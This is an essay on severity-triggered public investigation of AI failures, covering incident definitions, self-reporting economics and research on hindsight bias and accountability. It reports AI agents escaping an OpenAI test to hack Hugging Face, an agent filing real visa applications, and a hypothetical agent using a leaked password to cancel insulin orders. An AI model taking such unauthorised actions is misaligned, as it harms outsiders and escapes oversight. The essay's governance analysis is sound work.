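# Severity-triggered public review of AI failures and what it teaches

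## What a severity-triggered public review is

A severity-triggered public review is an investigation that begins when an incident reaches a stated level of harm or danger, called the severity threshold. A body independent of the firm carries it out, and anyone can read the result. When an airliner crashes, for example, a public board that neither the airline nor the manufacturer controls examines the wreckage, works out what happened and publishes its findings. The transport sector has used such reviews for decades, and hospitals use a similar but more private process. Since the summer of 2026, politicians and researchers have been asking whether AI companies need them too.

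In July 2026, several hundred AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own) got onto the open internet during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI. They extracted files and exposed credentials to its live systems (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*). The incident raises the question of who should have investigated it.

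No one was clearly responsible for reviewing what happened. OpenAI engaged two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general also opened inquiries, each under its own powers and for its own purposes.

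### Reporting, investigating, enforcing, suing

Those responses include activities with different purposes. Reporting means telling an authority or the public that something happened. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities, while Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Investigation means finding out how and why something happened, which METR and Redwood set out to do for part of the event.

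Enforcement begins when an authority asks whether somebody broke a rule and what penalty or order should follow. Litigation is a contest in court, which an injured company or person can start to recover damages. The two overlap when a state sues. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, the California Attorney General asks a San Francisco court to restrain OpenAI and fine it. The complaint's claims are allegations that no court has yet tested.

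These are worth keeping apart because they need different things from the same people. An investigator wants engineers to talk freely about what they overlooked, while a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer wants to establish what the company knew and when. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the details that make a report useful for preventing the next failure also help someone build a case.

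Nguyen and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that investigators who start with the model's behaviour and leave management's decisions for later may produce a report that helps the company defend itself. This seems right, but it is an objection to a narrow investigation, not to a separate one. An investigator trying to prevent a repeat also needs to know who decided to keep the test running after the warnings, and why that looked reasonable at the time.

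### Incident, accident and near miss

An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which a system caused or could have caused harm. An accident is an incident that caused serious harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Transport investigators, however, tend to reserve "incident" for less serious events, and people who write about AI apply it to nearly everything.

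*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions of an AI incident and finds that they disagree on whether near misses count. The OECD and the EU's AI Act define an incident by harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that almost caused harm. The definition determines which events are collected and, in law, who must report them.

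US agencies have recently set a different threshold. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which uses the federal government's current term for advanced AI, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits its operator set. Harm to an outsider is not required. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of such a breach but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

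So one event can be a full incident by the agencies' definition and a near miss, or less, by a definition based on harm. In an example from Hoefer, an Anthropic model practising on a copy of a US government form could not load the copy, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them. A threshold based on crossed boundaries would have caught this, along with many trivial events, but one based on harm would not.

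### The parts of a review

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) is testing an agent that manages stock for hospital pharmacies. The test uses simulated hospitals, but someone has left a working password for a real supplier in the test environment. The agent, which was told to cut waste, uses the password to cancel insulin orders at three real hospitals. Two of them borrow stock in time. At the third, a patient goes without insulin, spends two days in intensive care and recovers.

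Whether anyone investigates depends first on the trigger. If the trigger is mandatory and the threshold is serious injury, the patient's stay in intensive care automatically starts an investigation. A discretionary trigger leaves the decision to an official, who can take up a case that a fixed threshold would miss but can also drop one because her office is short of staff or the developer has political connections.

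A threshold based on outcomes selects failures partly by luck. If the third hospital had also borrowed insulin, there would have been no investigation, even though the password, the agent's behaviour and the lesson would all have been the same. GovAI recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious near misses as well as incidents. That deals with the luck, but somebody then has to judge what could have happened, which leaves far more room for argument than whether someone was admitted to hospital.

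Somebody also has to decide which side of the line the event falls on. The developer has the agent's logs but not the patient's chart, while the hospital has the chart but may think the supplier's computers failed. If the developer classifies the event, it can truthfully call it a temporary disruption to a supplier's ordering system, which sounds minor. The classification of the Hugging Face break-in depended on who made it and which definition they used. California's officials put the break-in below their reporting line, while the OECD's monitor, which collects AI harms from press reports, labelled it an incident in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

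The investigator needs both independence and skill, a combination that is scarce in AI. A health inspector could read the patient's chart but probably could not reconstruct why the agent cancelled the orders. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face case. Lawmakers have begun to respond, and *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one proposal in November 2026.

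Root cause analysis is a structured reconstruction of an event, done to find the conditions behind the last error. Here, a good investigator would look beyond the forgotten password and might find that nobody at the developer ever scanned test environments for live passwords, and that an alert about outside traffic went to a mailbox no one read at weekends.

A review can't work without evidence, so it needs the power to compel it. Arnold and Llerena point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena witnesses and documents. Aircraft operators must also preserve wreckage and records for it. An AI failure leaves logs, saved copies of the model and the agent's written reasoning, any of which a company may delete on a routine schedule. If our developer wipes test logs after thirty days and the investigators arrive on day forty, they can only interview people about what the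 logs contained.

A review that depends on a company's consent is weaker than one backed by formal powers. In a METR statement reposted by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood employee describe working at OpenAI's premises for six days, mostly on a single week of the agents' activity. Their scope excluded earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's own investigation process. Companies may resist even formal powers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California, in its lawsuit, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigators.

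The engineer who left the password behind knows that her team had asked for a scanning tool and that a manager postponed it. Whether she tells the investigators depends on testimony protection, a legal limit on using what people tell investigators to punish or sue them. One objection is that the patient may want to sue, and deserves the facts. A narrow rule can partly meet this objection by shielding the interview while leaving the logs, emails and purchase records open to the patient's lawyers. Only testing can show how much more candid this would make witnesses. GovAI proposes pilots of safe harbour arrangements for firms that report early and frankly, and current evidence supports little more than a pilot.

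Publishing the review lets other firms learn from it. If the test environment came from a template that four other developers also use, those four need to read about the password more than the first developer does. Some details should stay secret, such as the supplier's remaining weaknesses and the patient's name, so someone must decide what to redact. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. That is reassuring, but it also means that OpenAI, the subject of the inquiry, had a say in what the public would read.

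The last step is follow-up. The developer promises to scan for live passwords, and a year later someone checks whether it does and whether the other four developers do too. This step is the easiest to leave out because the failure is no longer in the news by then. Sidhu and colleagues caution that collecting information about incidents does not by itself lead to learning or reduce risk. GovAI would require developers to plan how to fix failures and have someone verify that they carried out those plans.

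### Two hypotheses

Supporters of such reviews expect them to produce learning, meaning a change in practice, in the firm or across the industry, that makes a similar failure less likely. If they are right, similar failures become rarer after public reviews of severe failures than they would otherwise have been, even at firms that nobody investigated. They could be wrong. For example, other developers might still be leaving live passwords in test environments two years after the report, only the investigated firm might improve, or failures might fall just as fast in industries without reviews.

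The rival hypothesis is that firms respond to the threshold with defensive disclosure, meaning they shape their reports to limit blame or liability. If so, the threshold changes what outsiders can see more than what firms do. Defensive disclosure takes four forms, and each should leave different evidence.

- A firm can avoid looking. The pharmacy developer cuts back monitoring of its test environments, because it cannot report what it does not know. Outsiders then discover a growing share of its failures.
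- It can classify events below the line. The intensive-care case becomes a supply disruption, and across the industry events pile up just under the threshold.
- It can say as little as the rule allows. The developer fills in every box on the form, and no reader can tell from it that a password was involved.
- It can bury the facts in volume. The developer files 900 reports in a month, one of which concerns the insulin.

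Three findings could count against this hypothesis. Firms might find more of their own failures after a review regime begins. Independent graders working from the raw records might agree with the firms' severity ratings. Reports might be specific enough for a competitor to act on.

Learning and defensive disclosure can occur together, even within one company. The developer's engineers may fix the password problem in a week while its lawyers send the regulator two bland sentences, from which the other four developers learn nothing. A review regime could also make the failures it investigates rarer while leading firms to keep quiet about near misses just below its threshold. The hypotheses differ on which effect is larger, and the answer may well depend on how the review is designed. For instance, protecting testimony mainly affects how much people say, while a duty to keep logs mainly affects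 whether firms can choose not to look for problems.

### What the evidence can show

Economic models show what firms would do if they weighed the gains from knowing about a failure against the costs of having to report it. They can identify conditions under which a firm benefits from not knowing, but not how often real firms face those conditions. Experiments can establish that the prospect of blame causes people to hold back, because researchers assign that prospect at random, but a volunteer doing a short task is in a quite different situation from a company with a legal department.

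Natural experiments, in which a rule changes for some organisations and not for others, are closer to real public review, but the easiest outcome to measure is often the number of reports rather than the number of failures. Transport boards have long records, and airliner crashes are very hard to hide. But there is no comparison group to separate the boards' effect from that of better engines, training and navigation, which also made flying safer. Automated vehicles are technologically closer to AI, but they involve fewer firms and have a shorter history. The AI incidents of 2026 bear directly on the question, but a few months is too short to see whether a type of failure has become rarer.

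Counts of reports run through much of this evidence, and they are treacherous. The number of reports is a product:

reports = failures × share detected × share classified above the line × share of those reported

Suppose a firm has 100 failures. It detects half of them, classifies half of those as reportable and reports 80 per cent of the reportable ones, which makes 20 reports. If failures then fall to 70 while better monitoring raises the detected share to 90 per cent, the firm files about 25 reports. Failures have dropped by 30 per cent but reports have risen by a quarter, and a newspaper that has only the reports will write that things are getting worse. Likewise, a firm that stops looking for failures will file fewer reports even if its failures increase.

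Many failures can go undetected. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent. The number of incidents made public also depends on the rule for disclosure. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the six incidents OpenAI made public in September 2026 were its first reports under a new disclosure framework. A jump in the count that month would have followed from the framework whether or not the agents were behaving any worse.

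The field has not even settled what counts as one failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 cases, spread across 10 runs, in which agents acted beyond the limits of the test. It added that these were not separate incidents, because most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The total could defensibly be reported as 19, 10 or "a few". Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the field's open problems.

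The best way to tell whether a rise in reports means more failures is to compare it with a second count from people who have no stake in the first. If reports rise while hospitals, insurers or victims see no more harm than before, candour or better detection is the likelier explanation. If both rise, failures are probably increasing. For many control incidents, no second count exists. Hugging Face was in a position to notice a break-in to its own systems, but when an agent crosses a boundary inside its developer's private test environment, there may be nobody outside the company to notice.

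## Economic models of looking for and reporting failures

Before a regulator receives a report of a failure, the firm has decided to look for failures and to disclose what it found. Economists have modelled both decisions, mostly for polluters. Their models show how tougher scrutiny can expose failures but can also lead a firm to stop looking for them.

### Reporting a known failure

Suppose a firm already knows about a failure. Reporting costs it R, which covers any fine, the lawyers and the customers who leave. If the firm conceals the failure, there is a chance q that someone exposes it, and the firm then pays a larger penalty, F. A firm that cares only about its average cost reports when

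R < qF

If F is 60 and the chance of exposure is one in ten, concealment costs the firm 6 on average, so it reports if reporting costs less than 6. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) bases its model on the same condition, with R counting only the fine. Arun Malik published a related analysis of self-reporting by polluters in 1993, which Kaplow and Shavell describe as independent of theirs.

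A regulator can use the condition to set fines, charging offenders who confess the amount they would expect to pay if they kept quiet, or slightly less. Offenders then confess, and because breaking the rule costs them about as much as before, nobody has a new reason to break it. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't have to inspect firms that have confessed. If 200 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule and the regulator inspects one in ten, it makes 100 inspections without self-reporting. With self-reporting, it inspects one in ten of the remaining 800 firms and makes 80.

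Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to harms of different sizes. In their best scheme, firms that report nothing face the most inspections. The inspection rate falls as the reported harm gets worse, and it reaches zero for firms that confess to the worst harms, because inspections in the model serve only to catch liars and nobody gains by falsely confessing to the worst harm. This makes the scheme hard to apply directly to public review, which tries to find out why something happened and so has good reason to study the cases that the model leaves uninspected. But the model also implies that a regime makes silence safer if it sends all its investigators to severe, admitted failures and none to firms that report nothing.

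Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why many real firms stay silent: the discount for confessing may be too small, some offenders underestimate the penalty or the odds of exposure, and others correctly judge those odds to be low. They also mention firms that do not know what they have done, such as one that uses a chemical without realising that the law treats it as toxic. Their main model leaves such firms out because it assumes that everyone knows their own acts, which is a big assumption for any complicated technology.

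### Deciding whether to look

During an expensive environmental review, the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, discovered that beer spilled in manufacturing was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) open *Environmental Self-Auditing* with this case. They ask what happens when a firm has to investigate before it can fix a problem, but investigating makes the firm easier to catch because it leaves behind documents and employees who have read them.

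In one of their examples, the regulator detects a harm 30 per cent of the time if the firm has looked for it and 15 per cent of the time if it has not. If the harm is 100, the regulator must set the fine at about 333 so that a firm that has looked pays for the full harm on average. With that fine, a firm that has not looked pays only 50 on average.

If repairing a harm of 100 would cost 70, society gains 30 from finding and repairing it, minus the cost of looking. But the firm would rather not look, because its expected fine of 50 is less than the cost of the repair. If the repair would cost 150, nobody should make it, and looking doubles the firm's expected fine from 50 to 100. In both cases the firm has too little reason to look. Doubling the fine would make looking worthwhile in the first case, but firms that had looked would then be willing to spend up to 200 to repair a harm of 100.

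### A worked example

The decisions to look and to report affect each other. Take the developer of the hospital pharmacy agent again, this time before any accident, with live passwords sitting in its test environments. The figures are purely illustrative, in millions of dollars. Scanning for passwords costs 1. Removing them saves the developer 5 in wasted engineering time. If it never looks, accidents will cost it 4 on average. The penalty for concealing a known failure is 60. The developer looks when

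1 + (the smaller of R and qF) − 5 < 4

The left side is the cost of looking, plus the cost of reporting or concealing, whichever is lower, minus the saving from the fix. The right side is the cost of never looking.

| Cost of reporting (R) | Chance of exposure (q) | Look, fix, conceal | Look, fix, report | Never look | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Fix quietly |
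| 10 | 0.25 | 11 | 6 | 4 | Never look |
| 5 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Fix and report |
| 5 | 0.25 | 11 | 1 | 4 | Fix and report |

At first, reporting costs 10 and the chance of exposure is one in ten. The developer scans and removes the passwords but tells nobody, at a net cost of 2. Other developers learn nothing.

The government then hires more investigators, and the chance of exposure rises to one in four. Concealment now costs 15 on average, so a developer that had found the passwords would rather report them. But looking and reporting would cost 6 in total, while never looking costs 4, so the developer cancels the scan and the passwords stay where they are. A regulator that counts reports sees none before or after the reform, even though the developer has gone from fixing its failures to not knowing about them.

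When R is 10, the developer never reports, whatever the chance of exposure. It fixes the problem quietly if that chance is below about 13 per cent and stops looking if it is higher. If R is cut to 5, the developer looks and reports at either chance of exposure, for a net cost of 1.

The most important assumption is that the extra investigators catch developers that conceal failures but don't change the cost of never looking, which stays at 4. If they also found failures that the developer had never looked for, and held it responsible for not looking, that cost would rise. Once it passed 6, the developer would look and report even with R at 10 and q at 0.25. A public review could raise the cost in this way if investigators asked why nobody had run a scan and published the answer. But it could discourage developers from looking if investigators relied mainly on the developers' own files, because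 the developers with the most incriminating files are often those that looked.

The example also assumes the developer can fix the problem without anyone noticing, which is plausible for passwords in a test environment but not for a fault that customers must patch themselves. It treats the company as a single decision-maker that knows the odds, when in practice an engineer might leak what a manager wants to hide. It begins with the passwords already in place, so it cannot show whether a low reporting burden makes firms careless about leaving them there.

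### Making ignorance more expensive

Evidence from environmental law suggests this last omission matters. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when some states protected firms that audited themselves. Pollution tended to fall where the law kept audit findings confidential or gave limited immunity from penalties, but it rose where immunity was sweeping. They attribute the rise to firms having less reason to prevent violations, so R can be too low as well as too high.

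There is also a theoretical case for moderate fines. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, show that when polluters must report on themselves, lower fines for breaking the standard can increase compliance. In the notation here, lowering that fine reduces R without reducing F.

Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that, ideally, a firm that had not looked for failures would pay a higher fine than one that had, whether or not either firm fixed or reported anything. Because regulators can rarely tell whether a firm has looked, they propose several substitutes for this rule.

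One proposal is to fine a firm less when revealing internal documents helped the regulator find the violation, since firms that look for problems are more likely to have such documents. In the article's example, these documents figure in 70 per cent of detections at firms that looked and 20 per cent at firms that did not. Fines of one and a third times the harm with documents, and eight times the harm without, then make both kinds of firm pay for the harm on average. (The article's text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the calculation works only with one and a third.) A court seems very unlikely to approve a fine of eight times the harm because no revealing documents were found. Still, the usual practice is the opposite of the proposal, and treats an incriminating memo as a reason to punish more.

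Pfaff and Sanchirico also consider an additional fine for harms that the firm would have fixed if it had known about them. This too reverses the usual practice in criminal law, which is to punish a firm more heavily if it knew about a harm and did not fix it. The regulator would need a good estimate of repair costs, but that seems manageable in cases like the live passwords, where the fix is cheap and obvious.

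A discount for disclosure is simpler, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted one in 1995. Its weakness is that a firm can report small violations in the hope that the regulator will not look for large ones. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations firms reported under the EPA's policy were typically minor. Much of this pattern may be due to the policy itself rather than to firms trying to divert attention. The policy offered no discount for violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, so firms had little reason to report those.

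### When silence counts as bad news

Some economists argue that firms will disclose even if no regulator makes them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So he tells them the number, even when it is low. Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year.

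Unravelling would change the worked example. Suppose customers' distrust costs any silent developer 5, because they cannot tell one that conceals from one that never looked. With R at 10 and q at 0.1, concealing now costs 7 and never looking costs 9. Looking and reporting still costs 6, so the developer reports without any change in the law.

The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Suppose instead that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that half of all sellers never counted. Silence is then weaker evidence of a low number, because the seller may not know the number. Buyers should value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples, on average, and every seller who has counted fewer than that will keep quiet. In the same way, firms that never look for failures make it easier for other firms to conceal the failures they find.

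Buyers also need to know a problem might exist before they can ask about it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that a monopolist is less likely to disclose a product's bad effects when more of its customers are unaware that such effects might exist. Few hospitals buying a stock-management agent would think to ask about passwords in the developer's test environments.

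Buyers can't infer much from a seller's silence unless good sellers can prove that they are good. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's safety record is closer to the doctor's claim. Nobody can easily verify that a company has had no serious failures, particularly when, as with the British test runs, a careful reviewer could count the same events as 10 or 19. Customers may therefore be unable to infer much from a developer's silence.

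Finally, Grossman assumes that disclosure itself costs nothing. But a company that admits a failure may lose a lawsuit as well as sales, and these losses can outweigh the benefit of looking honest to customers.

These conditions come closest to holding after a conspicuous disaster, when everyone knows that something went wrong and expects an explanation. They are least likely to hold for a near miss inside a company, because outsiders do not know it happened. So unravelling does little to bring about disclosure of events below a severity threshold.

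### Does severity identify the failures worth studying?

A severity threshold selects the worst outcomes, which are not always the worst failures. Suppose ten developers leave live passwords in their test environments, and each has a 5 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone as a result within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 40 per cent, but that developer may have been no more careless than the other nine. In *Accidents and Aggregates*, Fennell compares the law's response to accidents to turning a greyscale image into black and white, because it reduces many degrees of risky conduct to a yes or no about liability.

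This is a serious objection to using severity to decide who deserves blame, but it has less force if the aim is to learn. Chance affects which flaws cause severe harm, but more dangerous flaws are more likely to cause it. A flaw with a 5 per cent chance of injuring someone produces, on average, ten times as many injuries as an equally common flaw with a 0.5 per cent chance, so investigating injuries will usually lead to the more dangerous flaw. The method misses dangers that have not yet caused any severe harm, which in a new industry could include some of the largest.

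It also gives investigators very few cases. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) ask how organisations learn from almost no examples. One strategy, used in root cause analysis, is to examine more details of a single event and consider more interpretations of it. Another, used in near-miss reporting, is to study events that nearly happened or could have happened.

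Single events and near misses are both hard to interpret. One event fits many explanations, and March and colleagues point out that organisations need to agree on an interpretation as well as find the right one. An official report may produce agreement without being correct. Near misses are also ambiguous. In the pharmacy example, two of the three hospitals borrowed insulin in time, which could show that hospitals cope well with supply failures or that the patients were lucky.

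Near misses are useful substitutes for accidents only if the two have similar causes. Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents in the 1930s, proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. This ratio could hold even if the causes were entirely different. In offices, for example, paper cuts outnumber fatal heart attacks but have nothing to do with them. The ratio therefore does not show that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones, as many safety managers concluded.

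In the largest study here, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used data on 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether lesser incidents in one year predict a death in the next. After they accounted for hours worked and for the other types of incident, each additional permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a fatal year by 37 per cent, and injuries that only caused lost working days did not predict deaths. Before these adjustments, each additional disabling injury multiplied the odds by 6.6, and each additional injury that caused lost working days raised them by 10 per cent. Much of this was because large mines have more accidents of every kind.

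Incidents without any injury still did, though only by 2 per cent each. The incidents that US mines must report include unplanned explosions, roof falls and workers being trapped for half an hour or more, any of which could kill someone. These near misses may have remained informative for that reason, while many of the injuries were never likely to be fatal. The study does not test this explanation. Although near misses predict deaths, the two may not share a direct cause, since bad management could produce both roof falls and unrelated deaths.

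*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), a thesis by Linda Wright, compared the causes of near misses, events that caused damage, and events that caused injury or death. It identified 750 causal factors of 21 types in 240 events at one company. Only training, procedures and errors from lack of knowledge differed significantly in frequency between the three levels of severity. Wright calls this qualified support for the idea that minor and serious events have common causes. The qualification is important because each type had only about 36 examples on average, spread over the three levels, so the study could easily have missed real differences. The three types that did differ are also among the first things a company would try to change after a review.

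The result is clearer when the events are all of one kind. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied cases in which Dutch trains passed a red signal and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. This is to be expected, because whether a train that passes a red signal hits anything depends largely on where the other trains are.

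The sceptics mostly object to a broader claim. As Dunlop reports in *Beyond the safety triangle*, the safety researcher Andrew Hale rejects the idea that minor and major incidents generally have the same causes, and recommends concentrating on the incidents that could lead to a major disaster. The Dutch result is compatible with this. Near misses can substitute for accidents when both begin in the same way and the outcome depends on chance, but all of a company's minor mishaps taken together probably can't.

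For the pharmacy developer, this means an incident in which an agent finds a live password and does nothing with it deserves study, because the next agent might use it to cancel an insulin order. Miscounting the boxes on a simulated shelf probably doesn't deserve study, even if an agent does it 300 times.

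## Experiments on blame, accountability and review

In the economic models, a review is a cost to the firm and a chance of exposure. Investigators must also judge what people should have done, and those people must decide how frankly to explain themselves. Psychologists have studied both the judging and the explaining in the laboratory, mostly with students reading short written cases. Economists have tested audits and inspections in real workplaces.

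### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Investigators of a grave failure already know how it ended. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, tested how such knowledge affects judgement. Students at two Israeli universities read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group heard nothing about how the event ended. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of them heard something false. These are the average estimates from one version of the experiment, with 20 students in each group:

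| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Hearing an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points across all the events. It also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who thought the British had won gave much more weight to the caution British officers had learned from early defeats than did those who thought the Gurkhas had won. In the pharmacy example, once a patient had gone without insulin, the alert sent to an unread mailbox would look like the decisive warning, even if it had arrived among hundreds of false alarms.

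Fischhoff then told 80 other students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The average effect was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked another 94 students to guess what uninformed students had said. Telling people to disregard the outcome therefore seems to reduce hindsight bias very little.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology, but the failures are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact figures.

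Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even when everyone knows the odds. It differs from hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that demonstrated outcome bias, each with 20 to 111 students. In the first, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told the man died.

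The later experiments ruled out some explanations that would have made the students' judgments reasonable. Students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey also used bets decided by a fair roulette wheel, and students still judged the choice to be worse when the bet lost. In another experiment, students said whether they would let a classmate choose between decks of cards for them. In one version, the classmate lost with a deck of unknown composition and sensibly switched to an ordinary one. Of the 29 students who read this version, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose and only three became more willing.

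Most people know that they should not judge this way. Baron and Hershey asked eight students from the first experiment whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no had shown the bias anyway. The evidence for this bias is firmer than for hindsight. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 adults online and found gaps of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between ratings after success and after failure. Each participant saw only one outcome, as an investigator would. Among those who said outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64, but the group was so small that the gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

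Baron and Hershey told their students everything the decision-maker knew, but in a real inquiry the company at first knows much more than its investigators, so a bad outcome is legitimate evidence. Suppose half of all managers are careful and have a 5 per cent chance of an accident, while the other half are careless and have a 10 per cent chance. After an accident, the chance that the manager was careless rises from one half to two thirds. The severity of the accident should not raise it further. If the records already show exactly what the manager knew and did, the accident is no further evidence against her.

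### Near misses that look like successes

The same bias makes people judge lucky decisions too leniently. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed significantly. Because some participants worked for NASA, the study is more relevant to a corporate inquiry than most laboratory work, although rating a fictional manager is easier than criticising a colleague.

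In a second set of studies, people who had information about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering that estimate could be reasonable, since surviving a hazard several times is some evidence that it is less dangerous than it looked. A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), links riskier choices to seeing near misses as disasters that did not occur.

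Together, these findings are a problem for a review that starts only after grave harm, because it examines the cases investigators are most likely to judge too harshly and skips those that everyone is likely to take too lightly. If the third hospital had borrowed insulin in time, colleagues would probably have thought well of the manager who postponed the scanning tool, and she might have felt safe postponing it again. But because a patient went into intensive care, investigators will tend to judge the same decision reckless and the danger obvious.

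Baron and Hershey suggest re-analysing a bad decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. Fischhoff's second experiment implies that people who know the outcome are poor at this, so it might be better to ask people who don't. A review board could give outside engineers the developer's records up to the day before the incident, mixed with records from similar developers that had no incident, and ask which ones look dangerous. If the engineers could not pick out the developer that had the incident, the board's report should not call the warnings in that developer's records obvious. This would be hard to do for a famous incident, and the board would need access to the records of companies it was not investigating. But the board could also use those records to check whether the other developers had live passwords in their test environments.

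### What people do when they must explain themselves

Review also affects the people under review. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. Philip Tetlock, who has studied it for decades, told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability nearly always influences decisions but does not always improve them.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and identified conditions under which accountability encourages self-critical thought. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will be accountable, and they must not know their audience's views. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions. People who learn that they are accountable only after committing themselves tend to look for ways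 to justify what they have already done, and people who know the audience's views tend to move towards them. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) proposed a framework to predict when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

An inquiry after a disaster does not meet several of these conditions. The engineers made their decisions months earlier, and they can guess that the public wants to hear that someone should have prevented the harm, so they are likely to justify themselves in interviews. A mandatory trigger could help earlier, because engineers would know while making a decision that a serious accident would lead to questions about it. A discretionary trigger gives them less reason to expect those questions. With either trigger, the effect may be weak if serious accidents are rare, since few people prepare carefully for an interview that will probably never happen.

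Most of this research measures how well individuals think, but companies are more complicated. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, ran a simulated meeting with professional staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. At the pharmacy developer, those people might include the board, the hospitals and the company's lawyers. The engineers know what these people want much better than what a future investigator would want. Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

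It also matters whether people are accountable for results (outcome accountability) or for how they made the decision (process accountability). For example, a developer could answer for how many patients its agent harmed or for whether it tested the agent sensibly. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter on the choice managers face between the two, describes experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability, but also points out blind spots in that research. An obvious danger in a large company is that staff will learn to produce the paperwork for a careful decision without making one.

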